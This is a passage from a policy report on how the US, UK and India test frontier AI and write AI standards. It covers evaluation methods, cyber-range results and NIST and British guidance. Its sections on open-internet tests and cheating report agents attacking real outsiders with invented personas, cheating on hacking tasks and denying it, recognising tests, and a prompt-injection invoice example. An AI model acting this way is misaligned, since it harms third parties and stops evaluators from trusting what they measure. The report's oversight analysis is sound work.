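| **Second call (2025)** | |
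| IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras | Build Saakshya, a system of several AI agents for detecting deepfakes |
| IIT Mandi and Himachal Pradesh's forensic services | Build AI Vishleshak, which detects audio and video deepfakes and forged signatures |
| IIT Kharagpur | Detect faked voices in real time |
| Digital Futures Lab and Karya | Measure gender bias in language models used in farming |
| Globals ITES and IIIT Dharwad | Build Anvil, which attacks generative AI systems to find their weaknesses |

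Most projects on the list aim to produce a practical tool, and several have an obvious user. Himachal Pradesh's forensic service is a partner in AI Vishleshak, so its examiners can try the software on real cases and report any failures. IIT Kharagpur's detector could warn bank customers during a fraudulent call, before they send any money. The farming project addresses a fault that few foreign developers would look for, such as a chatbot that assumes every farmer is a man and gives a woman advice meant for her husband.

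That project is also meant to produce a public benchmark. Mayank Vatsa complained in October that India lacked these, among other things. AI Spectrum India describes the planned results as public datasets for dealing with gender bias. If the team publishes them, any developer could use them without waiting for the institute to open.

Anvil and Track-LLM come closest to what the British and American testers do. Anvil uses penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. But a company could use both tools on an ordinary chatbot, and the published descriptions don't show that either would measure whether a frontier model can help make a weapon.

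It is less clear which of the tools already work, and no regulator is known to have adopted any of them. The second group of teams was chosen little more than a year before December 2026, so it has had less time than the first to produce results. Deepfake detectors also need constant maintenance because the makers of fakes change their methods. A grant that ends when the prototype is finished may leave the police with software that is two years out of date.

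### How the American centre gets research without grants

The American centre relies on agreements that involve little or no payment, which suits an office with a small budget and expertise that others want. Many are cooperative research and development agreements, which let a federal laboratory work with a company, university or charity. US law allows the laboratory to contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not to pay its partner.

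By March 2026 the centre had research or data agreements with organisations including METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do; SecureBio, which works on biological threats; the think tanks RAND and CSIS; the company Scale AI; Carnegie Mellon University; and the University of Illinois. NIST's AI Consortium also linked it to more than 290 organisations. According to NIST, these partnerships give the centre private benchmarks and company data on the spread of AI, and let it share benchmarks it has improved. The centre has separate agreements with frontier developers, the British institute and the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies.

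An agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, shows what the centre can gain this way. Companies often refuse to share a model or dataset because it contains trade secrets or personal information, while the government may have test questions that it can't show to a company. OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets researchers analyse data without seeing it or receiving a copy, according to *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* (Collins, 2026). The partners want to find out whether evaluations can work in a similar way, with the developer's model and the testers' questions both kept secret from the other side.

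If the method works, it could remove one of the main reasons companies refuse access to outside testers. It would be especially useful to India, which has no secure laboratory for unreleased models and little money to build one. But the centre announced the agreement only in March 2026 and has not published any results from it. NIST plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards, so companies could still refuse to take part.

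Unpaid partners will do the work that interests them, at their own pace, and can leave when a paying client comes along. These partnerships also don't give the centre money to replace the staff it has lost. IFP proposes that Congress create a foundation to collect money from industry and charities for NIST's work. The foundation would pay for fellowships and larger projects, but would also make the centre partly dependent on donations from the industry it tests.

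## How do governments test advanced AI models, and what have they found?

Government testers can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. What they can learn depends on which version the company supplies, how much computing power they use and how often they repeat the test. The British and American evidence so far is strongest on hacking, where a model either breaks in or fails to, and weaker on how a model would behave outside the laboratory.

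### From agreement to report

The US centre signed access agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the Commerce Secretary's directions and Trump's AI Action Plan. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that government staff can test the models before and after release, and in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS taskforce. When the agreements were signed, the centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

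The UK's AI Security Institute also has voluntary arrangements with AI companies. It works with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and agreed in May 2026 to study dangerous capabilities and safeguards with Microsoft.

Testers also have to choose which version of a model to test. Companies usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, then add filters, often called classifiers, that block harmful questions and answers. Measuring what a model can do requires turning the filters off, because testers can't judge ability from a blocked answer. When CAISI measured the abilities of three American models for its July assessment of GLM-5.2, it ran them without the filters but with their trained refusals intact, so the scores could still be too low. To test the safeguards themselves, CAISI used the versions on sale to the public.

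Governments can test an open-weight model without an agreement with its developer. The centre downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on rented servers instead of using the developer's online service. It first reproduced some of the scores Z.ai had published to check that it had set the model up correctly.

Testers then choose tasks that fit the harm they are worried about. In biology and chemistry, Britain's AI Security Institute uses private sets of questions on general knowledge, experimental design and laboratory technique. Human experts scored 48% on its chemistry questions and 38% on its biology questions. The institute reported that by December 2025 the best models had far surpassed biologists with doctorates and were catching up fast in chemistry. But these scores don't show that a novice with a chatbot could make a pathogen, because a person can know how an experiment works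 and still fail to carry it out.

Hacking tests come closer to the real activity. The simplest are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a small practice system and find a hidden string of characters. The British institute has 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes dozens of steps.

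For these tasks the model works as an agent, which means it runs a command, reads the result and chooses its next step. Testers limit the number of tokens (fragments of text) that the model can read and write. A low limit makes models easier to compare but can hide what they could do with more time. Software scores most answers. Where there is no single right answer, another AI model often marks the response, and staff read transcripts for signs that something went wrong.

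Testers tell developers about the weaknesses they find, and officials receive briefings, but the results are not always published. In late 2024 the British and American institutes published joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. But NIST's list of the centre's publications includes only a few of its 40 or more evaluations, and the White House halted the centre's public reports in 2026. The published American evaluations are therefore a small sample, weighted towards Chinese models.

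### Inspect

Both countries run their tests on Inspect, the British institute's free evaluation software. An evaluator supplies the tasks, chooses which tools the model may use and defines how to mark the results. Inspect then runs the tasks and records each step, so a second team can repeat the test on another model.

The institute has since added a library of ready-made evaluations, tools for running agents in isolation, and Inspect Scout, a program for searching transcripts. In 2026 it released optstop, which saves computing power by ending a test once the estimate is precise enough.

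The US centre used Inspect's standard agent in its assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and it rebuilt ExploitBench, a public hacking test, to run on Inspect. Sharing software makes the two governments' methods easier to compare, but a flaw in it could affect both sets of results, although outsiders can examine the code.

### What the American centre found in Chinese models

The centre's first large public comparison appeared on 30 September 2025. Its staff tested three models from DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists the main results:

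- The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.
- That same model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards). The American models answered 8%.
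- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

In May 2026, CAISI reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it had tested on nine benchmarks in hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The model performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old, according to DeepSeek's own figures. CAISI found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, then about eight months old. V4 Pro lagged furthest behind on tests that were not in DeepSeek's report. On private abstract reasoning puzzles, it scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

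The centre combined each model's scores into one using a method from school examinations. Each model *i* gets an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). The centre chooses the values that best fit all the results, then converts abilities to a scale on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

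The GLM-5.2 assessment followed in July. The centre judged that the model was probably the most capable open-weight system when it was released, and that it matched GPT-5.2, a model six months older, overall. The table shows percentage scores from that assessment.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CTF-Archive-Diamond** (hacking challenges) | 39.3 | 32, estimated from part of the test | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
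| **ExploitBench** (exploiting browser flaws) | 21.4 | Not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| **PortBench** (rewriting programs in another language; private) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| **SWE-Bench Verified** (repairing real software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| **GPQA-Diamond** (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| **OTIS-AIME 2025** (advanced school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

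All five models score at least 97% on the mathematics test, so it no longer distinguishes them. Almost all the useful information is in the first three rows.

GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, and none of the publicly available attacks the centre tried could hijack an agent built on it. But it never refused to help with any of ten tasks that involved developing working exploits, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its refusals altogether.

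### Are these comparisons fair?

Politics affected the presentation more than the measurements. Announcing the 2025 results, Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The tests covered only one Chinese company, so they could not support a conclusion about all foreign AI. NIST also announced that DeepSeek lagged in adoption, while reporting that downloads of its models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January. The announcement gave the 12-fold difference in agent hijacking without the underlying rates, so readers could not tell whether the American agents almost never failed or only failed less often.

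The cost comparison depended heavily on the choice of American model. In 2025, one American model was on average 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance. In 2026, the centre compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that met its conditions on performance and price, and reported that V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks.

The safeguard tests compared American models running with their makers' filters to Chinese models running without any. This is realistic for a company that downloads a Chinese model and adds no filters, but it overstates the risk for one that adds its own. The biology test also measured how readily and fully a model answered, but not whether the answer was correct, so a model that confidently gave useless advice would have looked dangerous.

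The test for Communist Party narratives is limited in a different way, because it covers only one government's influence, in line with the centre's mandate. A ministry in Delhi choosing between American and Chinese models would also want to know about American bias.

The evidence on capability is much better. The centre committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did worst. Some of the tests, such as PortBench, are private, which stops developers from training on the answers but also means outsiders cannot check the questions. Britain's AI Security Institute, which is not tasked with securing American dominance, reached a similar conclusion about hacking. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In July 2026 the two governments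 also assessed Kimi K3, another open-weight model, and found it behind the leading American models on cyber capability.

### A 32-step attack, ten times over

The British institute's best-known result comes from The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company's network. The attacker must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

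In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May the institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in six of ten attempts. This version was also the first model to complete the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

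Ten attempts can prove that something is possible, and for that a single success is enough. They are a poor guide to how often it will happen. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson method, which works for small samples, calculates it from the observed share *p* and the number of attempts *n*, with *z* = 1.96:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

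| Model on The Last Ones | Attempts finished | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mythos Preview, April 2026** | 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |
| **Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026** | 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% |
| **GPT-5.5, as first reported** | 2 of 10 | 20% | 6–51% |
| **GPT-5.5, as reported in May 2026** | 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |

The two intervals for Mythos Preview overlap widely. If both versions were equally good and finished nine attempts between them, their totals would differ by three or more about 37% of the time by chance. The claim that the newer version was better therefore needs other evidence, and its success on Cooling Tower provides some. Even a model that failed all ten attempts could have a true success rate as high as 28%.

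The exact rate may matter less for security than it seems. An attacker who succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of getting in at least once in ten independent attempts. Even at 11%, the bottom of the interval, the chance is more than two-thirds.

The range had no active defenders, however, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. In a real company, the first failed attempt might alert someone. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it had already been given access to. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, and it is now building ranges with defences.

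Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, reviewed the argument over whether Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Sceptics noted that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and had been released without causing a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to claims of imminent disaster, but it doesn't cast doubt on the test result, since a second model with the same ability makes that ability more widespread.

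The tests are also becoming too easy to measure further progress. The institute measures hacking tasks by how long they take an expert, and estimates the longest that models can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026, it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the trend, but nobody could tell by how much. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a small token budget. On ExploitBench, the highest score in the American centre's July table was 57.2%. In September, OpenAI reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra, according to Gooding in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, though the test setups may have differed.

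### What happened when agents had the open internet

In July 2026, the British institute ran a routine test that had an unintended result. It was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. The agents worked inside isolated virtual machines but had live internet access so they could download tools, and the developers' cyber filters were off. Allowing internet access and turning off the filters were both common practice, because testers wanted to know what a capable attacker could achieve.

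In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. It has found no evidence of real-world harm.

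Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The runs were not independent, because most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The Wilson formula for confidence intervals therefore doesn't apply, and 21% is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would misbehave in another 43 runs.

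The institute's own mistakes contributed. Some instructions wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. But in some runs an agent behaved this way even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. The institute has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test.

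The AI Security Institute used simulations for its September tests of GPT-6 Astra, which avoided the risk to outsiders. Testers looked for supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that the real target relies on. The institute found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

OpenAI says Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true if Astra behaves better across many situations but worse in the British scenario. However, OpenAI's claim is based on its own tests, and the British scenario matters more than the average for anyone maintaining public software.

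### Cheating and awareness of being tested

An evaluation is misleading if the model gets the right result in the wrong way. In July 2026 the UK institute published a study of how five models attempted hacking tasks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) gives the total as 475 runs per model. The institute counted an attempt to cheat whenever a model broke the rules or went outside the task to reach its goal, for instance by attacking the testing software instead of the practice target.

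All five models tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). With 475 runs, the intervals are roughly 11–18% and 10–16%, much narrower than with ten runs. They still overlap, so the figures don't show that the newer model is less prone to cheating. More capable models did not generally cheat more often, so the institute suspects that training methods matter more than ability.

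The true rates may be higher, because the institute used another AI model to find the cheating and it probably missed some. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that, when asked, models did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either.

The American centre had found the same problem in 2025, when Hamin and Edelman searched its old transcripts. Some models had looked up the answers online. Others had crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw, and the automatic marking counted this as a success. Cheating produced at least 0.3% of results on one hacking benchmark and 4.8% on another. These figures include only cheating that worked, so they are not directly comparable with the much higher British figures, which count every attempt.

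Successful cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. The British institute reads transcripts by hand to prevent this and knows of no cheating that has inflated its published results. Reading them takes time that testers may not have when a company wants to release a model the following week. Cheating badly disrupted the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, the American nonprofit.

A model that recognises a test is harder to correct for. It might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Such recognition is possible in practice. In April 2026 the UK institute put an open-source agent in an isolated environment, and despite precautions the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it.

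If an agent in the July tests took the people it was deceiving for characters in an exercise, the results may also overstate how readily it would deceive people it believed to be real. The institute has mixed evidence on whether this happened and has not reached a conclusion. Either way, an agent that can't tell whether a person is real or fictional may harm real people.

Simulation makes it easier for a model to recognise a test, since a simulated network offers more clues than the open internet. Testers therefore have to trade safety against realism. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable, and that readers should weigh this lack of failures alongside the evidence that the model can recognise tests.

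### Have the tests changed a release?

There is no well-documented case of a British or American government test stopping a frontier model's release. Anthropic had already decided to withhold Mythos Preview from the public when the UK institute published its results. The June export restriction on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 interrupted access, but the administration cited the risk from foreign intelligence services as its reason.

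The decisive test of Astra was also the company's own. OpenAI concluded from its internal investigation that the model had reached "critical", the top level of cyber risk in its safety framework, which required stronger safeguards before deployment. The UK institute published its findings on supply-chain attacks on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. OpenAI may have known the findings earlier, since the institute had tested Astra before release.

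Tests have had more effect on safeguards. When companies fix the weaknesses that the British red team reports, they make a product safer without delaying it. Most of these fixes stay private, so outsiders cannot count them or tell whether any was important enough to have delayed a launch. The July tests also led OpenAI to promise a review of its procedures for outside testers, CyberScoop reported, after the institute and a private firm, Irregular, told the company that its models had gone beyond their intended limits. Closer supervision could prevent another accident, but it could also give OpenAI more say over how outsiders examine its products.

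### Has India tested a frontier model?

The Indian institute is not publicly known to have tested any frontier model, which is unsurprising since it has no known director or staff. Other parts of the government, such as the armed forces or the computer emergency team, may have run tests without announcing them. India has paid researchers to test mostly for bias, deepfakes and weaknesses in ordinary AI applications.

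India could begin testing without an agreement with any developer. It could download GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, as the American centre did, and run British evaluations on them in Inspect. It would pay only for staff and computing, and the IndiaAI Mission already has the chips.

India can test chatbots' safeguards in its own languages without special access, because the public versions are the right ones to test. The British institute's RealityTest, a June 2026 benchmark that checks in five languages whether an AI system admits to being one, shows that a small multilingual test is feasible. Companies might suspend accounts that send hundreds of harmful questions, so testers should ask them for permission first. India would need a negotiated agreement only if it wanted to test models before their release or with their filters switched off.

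## What technical standards and guidance has each country produced?

The United States has written far more guidance on AI than the other two countries, though many of the documents are still drafts. The United Kingdom wrote a short code on AI security and took it to a European standards body. India has mostly adopted international standards, and its telecoms engineers have added their own test procedures. Nearly all of the standards and guidance in the three countries are voluntary.

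To see what the documents mean in practice, suppose a bank wants an AI agent to handle customers' requests by reading messages, looking up accounts, changing addresses and making payments. The agent could save customers hours on the phone, but it could also send someone's savings to a thief.

### How does a voluntary standard gain force?

The simplest way is through a contract. If the bank buys its agent from a software company, it can write a named standard into the agreement. A supplier that ignores the standard has broken the contract, and the bank can claim damages or end the agreement.

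Government purchasing does the same on a larger scale. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* gives the example of SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Contractors must apply it under federal purchasing rules and FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. According to NIST, the US centre has also agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI systems when the government buys them.

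A regulator can refer to a standard when it inspects a company. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions to comment on NIST's work on agents before it influenced purchasing requirements and bank supervisors' actions.

Courts may use a standard to decide what counts as reasonable care. If a bank's AI agent pays a thief and the customer sues for negligence, her lawyer can point to a published list of precautions that the bank ignored. A bank that followed the list has a better defence, though not a certain one. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* expects regulators and plaintiffs to use NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile in this way, though this is a lawyers' forecast rather than a summary of decided cases.

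Legislators can also write a standard into law. A draft carries less weight than a final text by any of these routes, because the bank can fairly argue that its wording might still have changed.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released its main document on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework, on 26 January 2023, after Congress had called for one in a law of 2020. Version 1.0 is still the current one, but NIST is revising it. The framework is meant for organisations of any size in any industry, and it divides their work into four functions. For the bank they would mean roughly this:

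- **Govern:** The bank decides who is responsible for the agent, who may switch it off, and which risks need the board's approval.
- **Map:** Staff describe what the agent will do, whom it could affect and how it could go wrong. They might notice that elderly customers are likelier to believe a wrong answer.
- **Measure:** Testers find out how often the agent misunderstands a request, reveals private data or obeys a fraudster, and they keep checking after launch.
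- **Manage:** The bank deals with the worst risks first. It might limit the size of payments, add human checks or drop a feature.

In NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the govern function applies to all stages of an organisation's AI risk management, while the organisation can apply the other three functions (map, measure and manage) to a particular system at a particular stage.

The framework sets no safety threshold, so the bank must decide for itself whether one wrong payment in 100,000 is acceptable. This lets hospitals use the framework as well as banks, but it also makes a company's claim to follow it weak evidence of how safe its product is.

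In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. It is hard to predict how much the framework will change. Version 1.0 lists fairness, "with harmful bias managed", as a characteristic of a trustworthy system, and a broad edit could remove it. American laws against discrimination in lending would apply to banks either way.

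The best evidence that companies use the framework is their associations' response to this revision. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations asked the Commerce Department to keep the core structure. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) quotes their letter, which calls the framework "the cornerstone of trustworthy AI development" and mentions companies that had invested heavily in it. The associations are not neutral, since they like the framework partly because it is voluntary, but they are unlikely to have defended it if their members ignored it. The letter doesn't show that those members' systems cause less harm.

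NIST also writes profiles, which apply the framework to one technology or industry. It issued the final version of its generative AI profile, AI 600-1, in July 2024, according to Akin's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). The profile describes twelve risks, including what NIST calls confabulation, when a model confidently states something false. For example, the bank's agent might promise a customer a refund that doesn't exist. A profile for critical infrastructure is at a much earlier stage. NIST's page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), links to a concept note from April 2026.

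### Guidance on misuse and on evaluation

The American guidance most relevant to frontier developers has been in draft for more than two years. NIST published the first draft of AI 800-1 in July 2024 and the second, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), in January 2025. The second draft recommends that developers anticipate how someone might misuse a model, measure that risk before release, protect the model from theft and respond to misuse. It also recommends that they consider marginal risk, the harm that the model itself adds.

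Comments on the draft closed on 15 March 2025. NIST is not known to have issued a final version since, and it hasn't explained the delay. The draft carries the names of the AI Safety Institute and President Biden's commerce secretary, which may have made it less likely to be finalized under the next administration.

Work on evaluation has moved faster. In January 2026 the US centre released a first draft of AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the three stages the draft covers: choosing the aim and the benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The choice of benchmark would matter a great deal to the bank, because a supplier might advertise a high score in mathematics, which doesn't show whether the agent will confuse two payees with the same name.

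Evaluators abroad already use this draft, AI 800-2, as a reference. Guidance published in July by an international network of government testers (NAAIMES, 2026) refers readers to it for the difficulties of testing agents, such as isolating them.

Two companion reports are finished. AI 800-3, from February 2026, covers how much confidence to place in a score. It recommends generalised linear mixed models, a family of statistical methods similar to the formula the centre used to compare DeepSeek with American models. NIST's researchers tried the method on results from 22 frontier models and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. AI 800-4 covers monitoring AI systems after release. According to NIST (2026), the centre held three workshops and reviewed the literature for the report, and workshop participants repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods.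 The report therefore describes gaps more than it explains how to fill them.

The table gives the status of the main American documents in early December 2026, or at the latest date known.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Risk Management Framework 1.0** | Managing AI risks of all kinds | Final, January 2023; under revision |
| **AI 600-1** | Generative AI | Final, July 2024 |
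| **AI 800-1** | Misuse of powerful models | Second draft, January 2025 |
| **AI 800-2** | Benchmark evaluations | First draft, January 2026 |
| **AI 800-3** | Statistics for evaluations | Final report, February 2026 |
| **AI 800-4** | Monitoring after release | Final report, March 2026 |
| **Cyber AI Profile** | Securing AI, using it for defence and resisting AI-assisted attacks | Preliminary draft; comments closed January 2026 |
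| **SP 800-239** | Security of AI data centres | First draft; comments closed September 2026 |
| **SP 2400-102** | Names and categories for attacks on AI systems | First draft, November 2026; comments close 18 December |

NIST is drafting outlines for AI standards, which it calls "zero drafts", on testing AI systems and on documenting models and datasets. After public comment, it plans to give full texts to private standards organisations, where American companies are well represented, to develop into standards. NIST says this approach is meant to speed up the work and involve more people.

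### Rules for agents that can act

In February 2026, the US centre launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which is a programme of work rather than a standard. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three aims: to support industry-led agent standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, to encourage open-source protocols, and to fund or conduct research on agents' security and identity. The centre received about 400 submissions on agent security. In March it listed guidelines on the subject as forthcoming, and no final version is known.

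The most useful product so far is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), a post NIST published on 27 October 2026. It sets out ten principles for how a computer system establishes which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority.

A customer uploads an invoice and asks the bank's agent to pay it, but a thief has hidden text in the invoice telling the agent to send the money to his account instead. The agent has the authority to move money, and it follows the thief's instruction. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem.

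A bank that followed the tenets would give the agent its own identity instead of letting it log in as the customer. The customer would give the agent only the authority it needs, for a short time, and could revoke that authority. A separate program would apply fixed rules to every payment, so the model could propose a transfer but not approve it. A person would confirm any large or unusual payment, and the agent couldn't alter the record of its actions. The thief might still fool the model, but the payment program would reject a transfer to an unknown account. NIST therefore holds that "guardrails alone are insufficient", as quoted in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

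NIST admits that present technology can't fully meet all ten tenets. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence will test them in demonstrations and then write a detailed practice guide. More than 600 responses to an earlier concept paper show that companies are interested. No bank is publicly known to have built an agent that follows the tenets, but they were barely a month old at the start of December.

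Other American guidance covers AI incidents. In autumn 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of frontier models. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, these include watching for unexpected behaviour, confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government. The practices do not cover a bank using a finished product. The bank would gain more from NIST's planned update of SP 800-61, its general guide to computer security incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one part would cover cyber security and a possible second part would cover misuse and malfunction. The second part would fill a gap for the bank, because an agent can empty the wrong account without any attacker being involved.

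### Britain's code and its route into Europe

The British government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover a system's design, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. The code is voluntary, but it separates what developers and operators "shall" do from what they "should" do, so an auditor can check compliance with it more easily than with the American framework.

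For the bank's agent, a builder following the code would:

- study likely attacks, including hidden instructions, before designing the system;
- give the agent only the permissions on other systems that it needs to do its job;
- make sure that a person can understand and oversee what it does;
- keep a record of the data, models and prompts behind it, and check outside suppliers;
- test its security before launch, preferably with independent testers;
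- log its behaviour, fix flaws, and dispose of data and models safely at the end.

Much of this resembles the American tenets, but the code was written before banks had many agents and gives less guidance on delegated authority. It deals almost entirely with security, so an agent could comply with all 13 principles while treating every customer rudely or giving women worse service.

In spring 2026, the cyber security agencies of Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand helped to fill the gap on agents by jointly issuing *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The agencies advise organisations to introduce agents in stages and keep reassessing the threats, according to *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026). The bank might first let an agent answer questions about opening hours, and allow it to make payments only after months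 without problems.

The government always meant the code to become an international standard. It took the text to ETSI, a European standards body whose members include companies and governments from around the world. ETSI published a version as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, then turned it into a European Standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. The European Standard matters more because national standards organisations have to approve it and then adopt it in their own countries. Britain has had no vote on EU law since it left the EU in 2020, so this is one of the few ways it can still influence how European companies build AI systems.

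The standard remains voluntary in Europe too. ETSI's adoption of it shows that other countries' experts found the British text acceptable. There are no known public figures on how many companies follow it.

### Who checks that a company has followed a standard?

In October 2022 the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory launched the AI Standards Hub, with UK government support, to help smaller firms, which often don't know which standards exist. The hub runs a searchable database and training courses, and helps people take part in writing standards. It does not test products or award certificates.

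In third-party assurance, an outside firm checks an AI system or the company behind it, as an accountant audits a set of books. The British government would rather grow a private market for this than inspect every system itself. In November 2024 it estimated that 524 firms in the UK sold some form of AI assurance, worth about £1 billion a year to the economy. Many of those firms also do other work, so fewer than 524 specialise in assurance.

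Anyone can call themselves an AI auditor, which is the weakness of this market. In September 2025 DSIT published a plan to raise auditing standards, starting with a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills auditors need and advice on what information companies should give them. It also promised an £11 million fund for new methods. Starting with these basics makes sense, since a certificate is of little use until people agree on what the auditor should have checked. It also means the bank can hire an auditor for its agent today but has no official list of competent ones to choose from.

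### What India has adopted and what it has written

India's national standards body, the Bureau of Indian Standards, has an AI committee that follows the work of the main international committee, run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The bureau has adopted several ISO/IEC standards as Indian standards without changing the text. The most important is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI.

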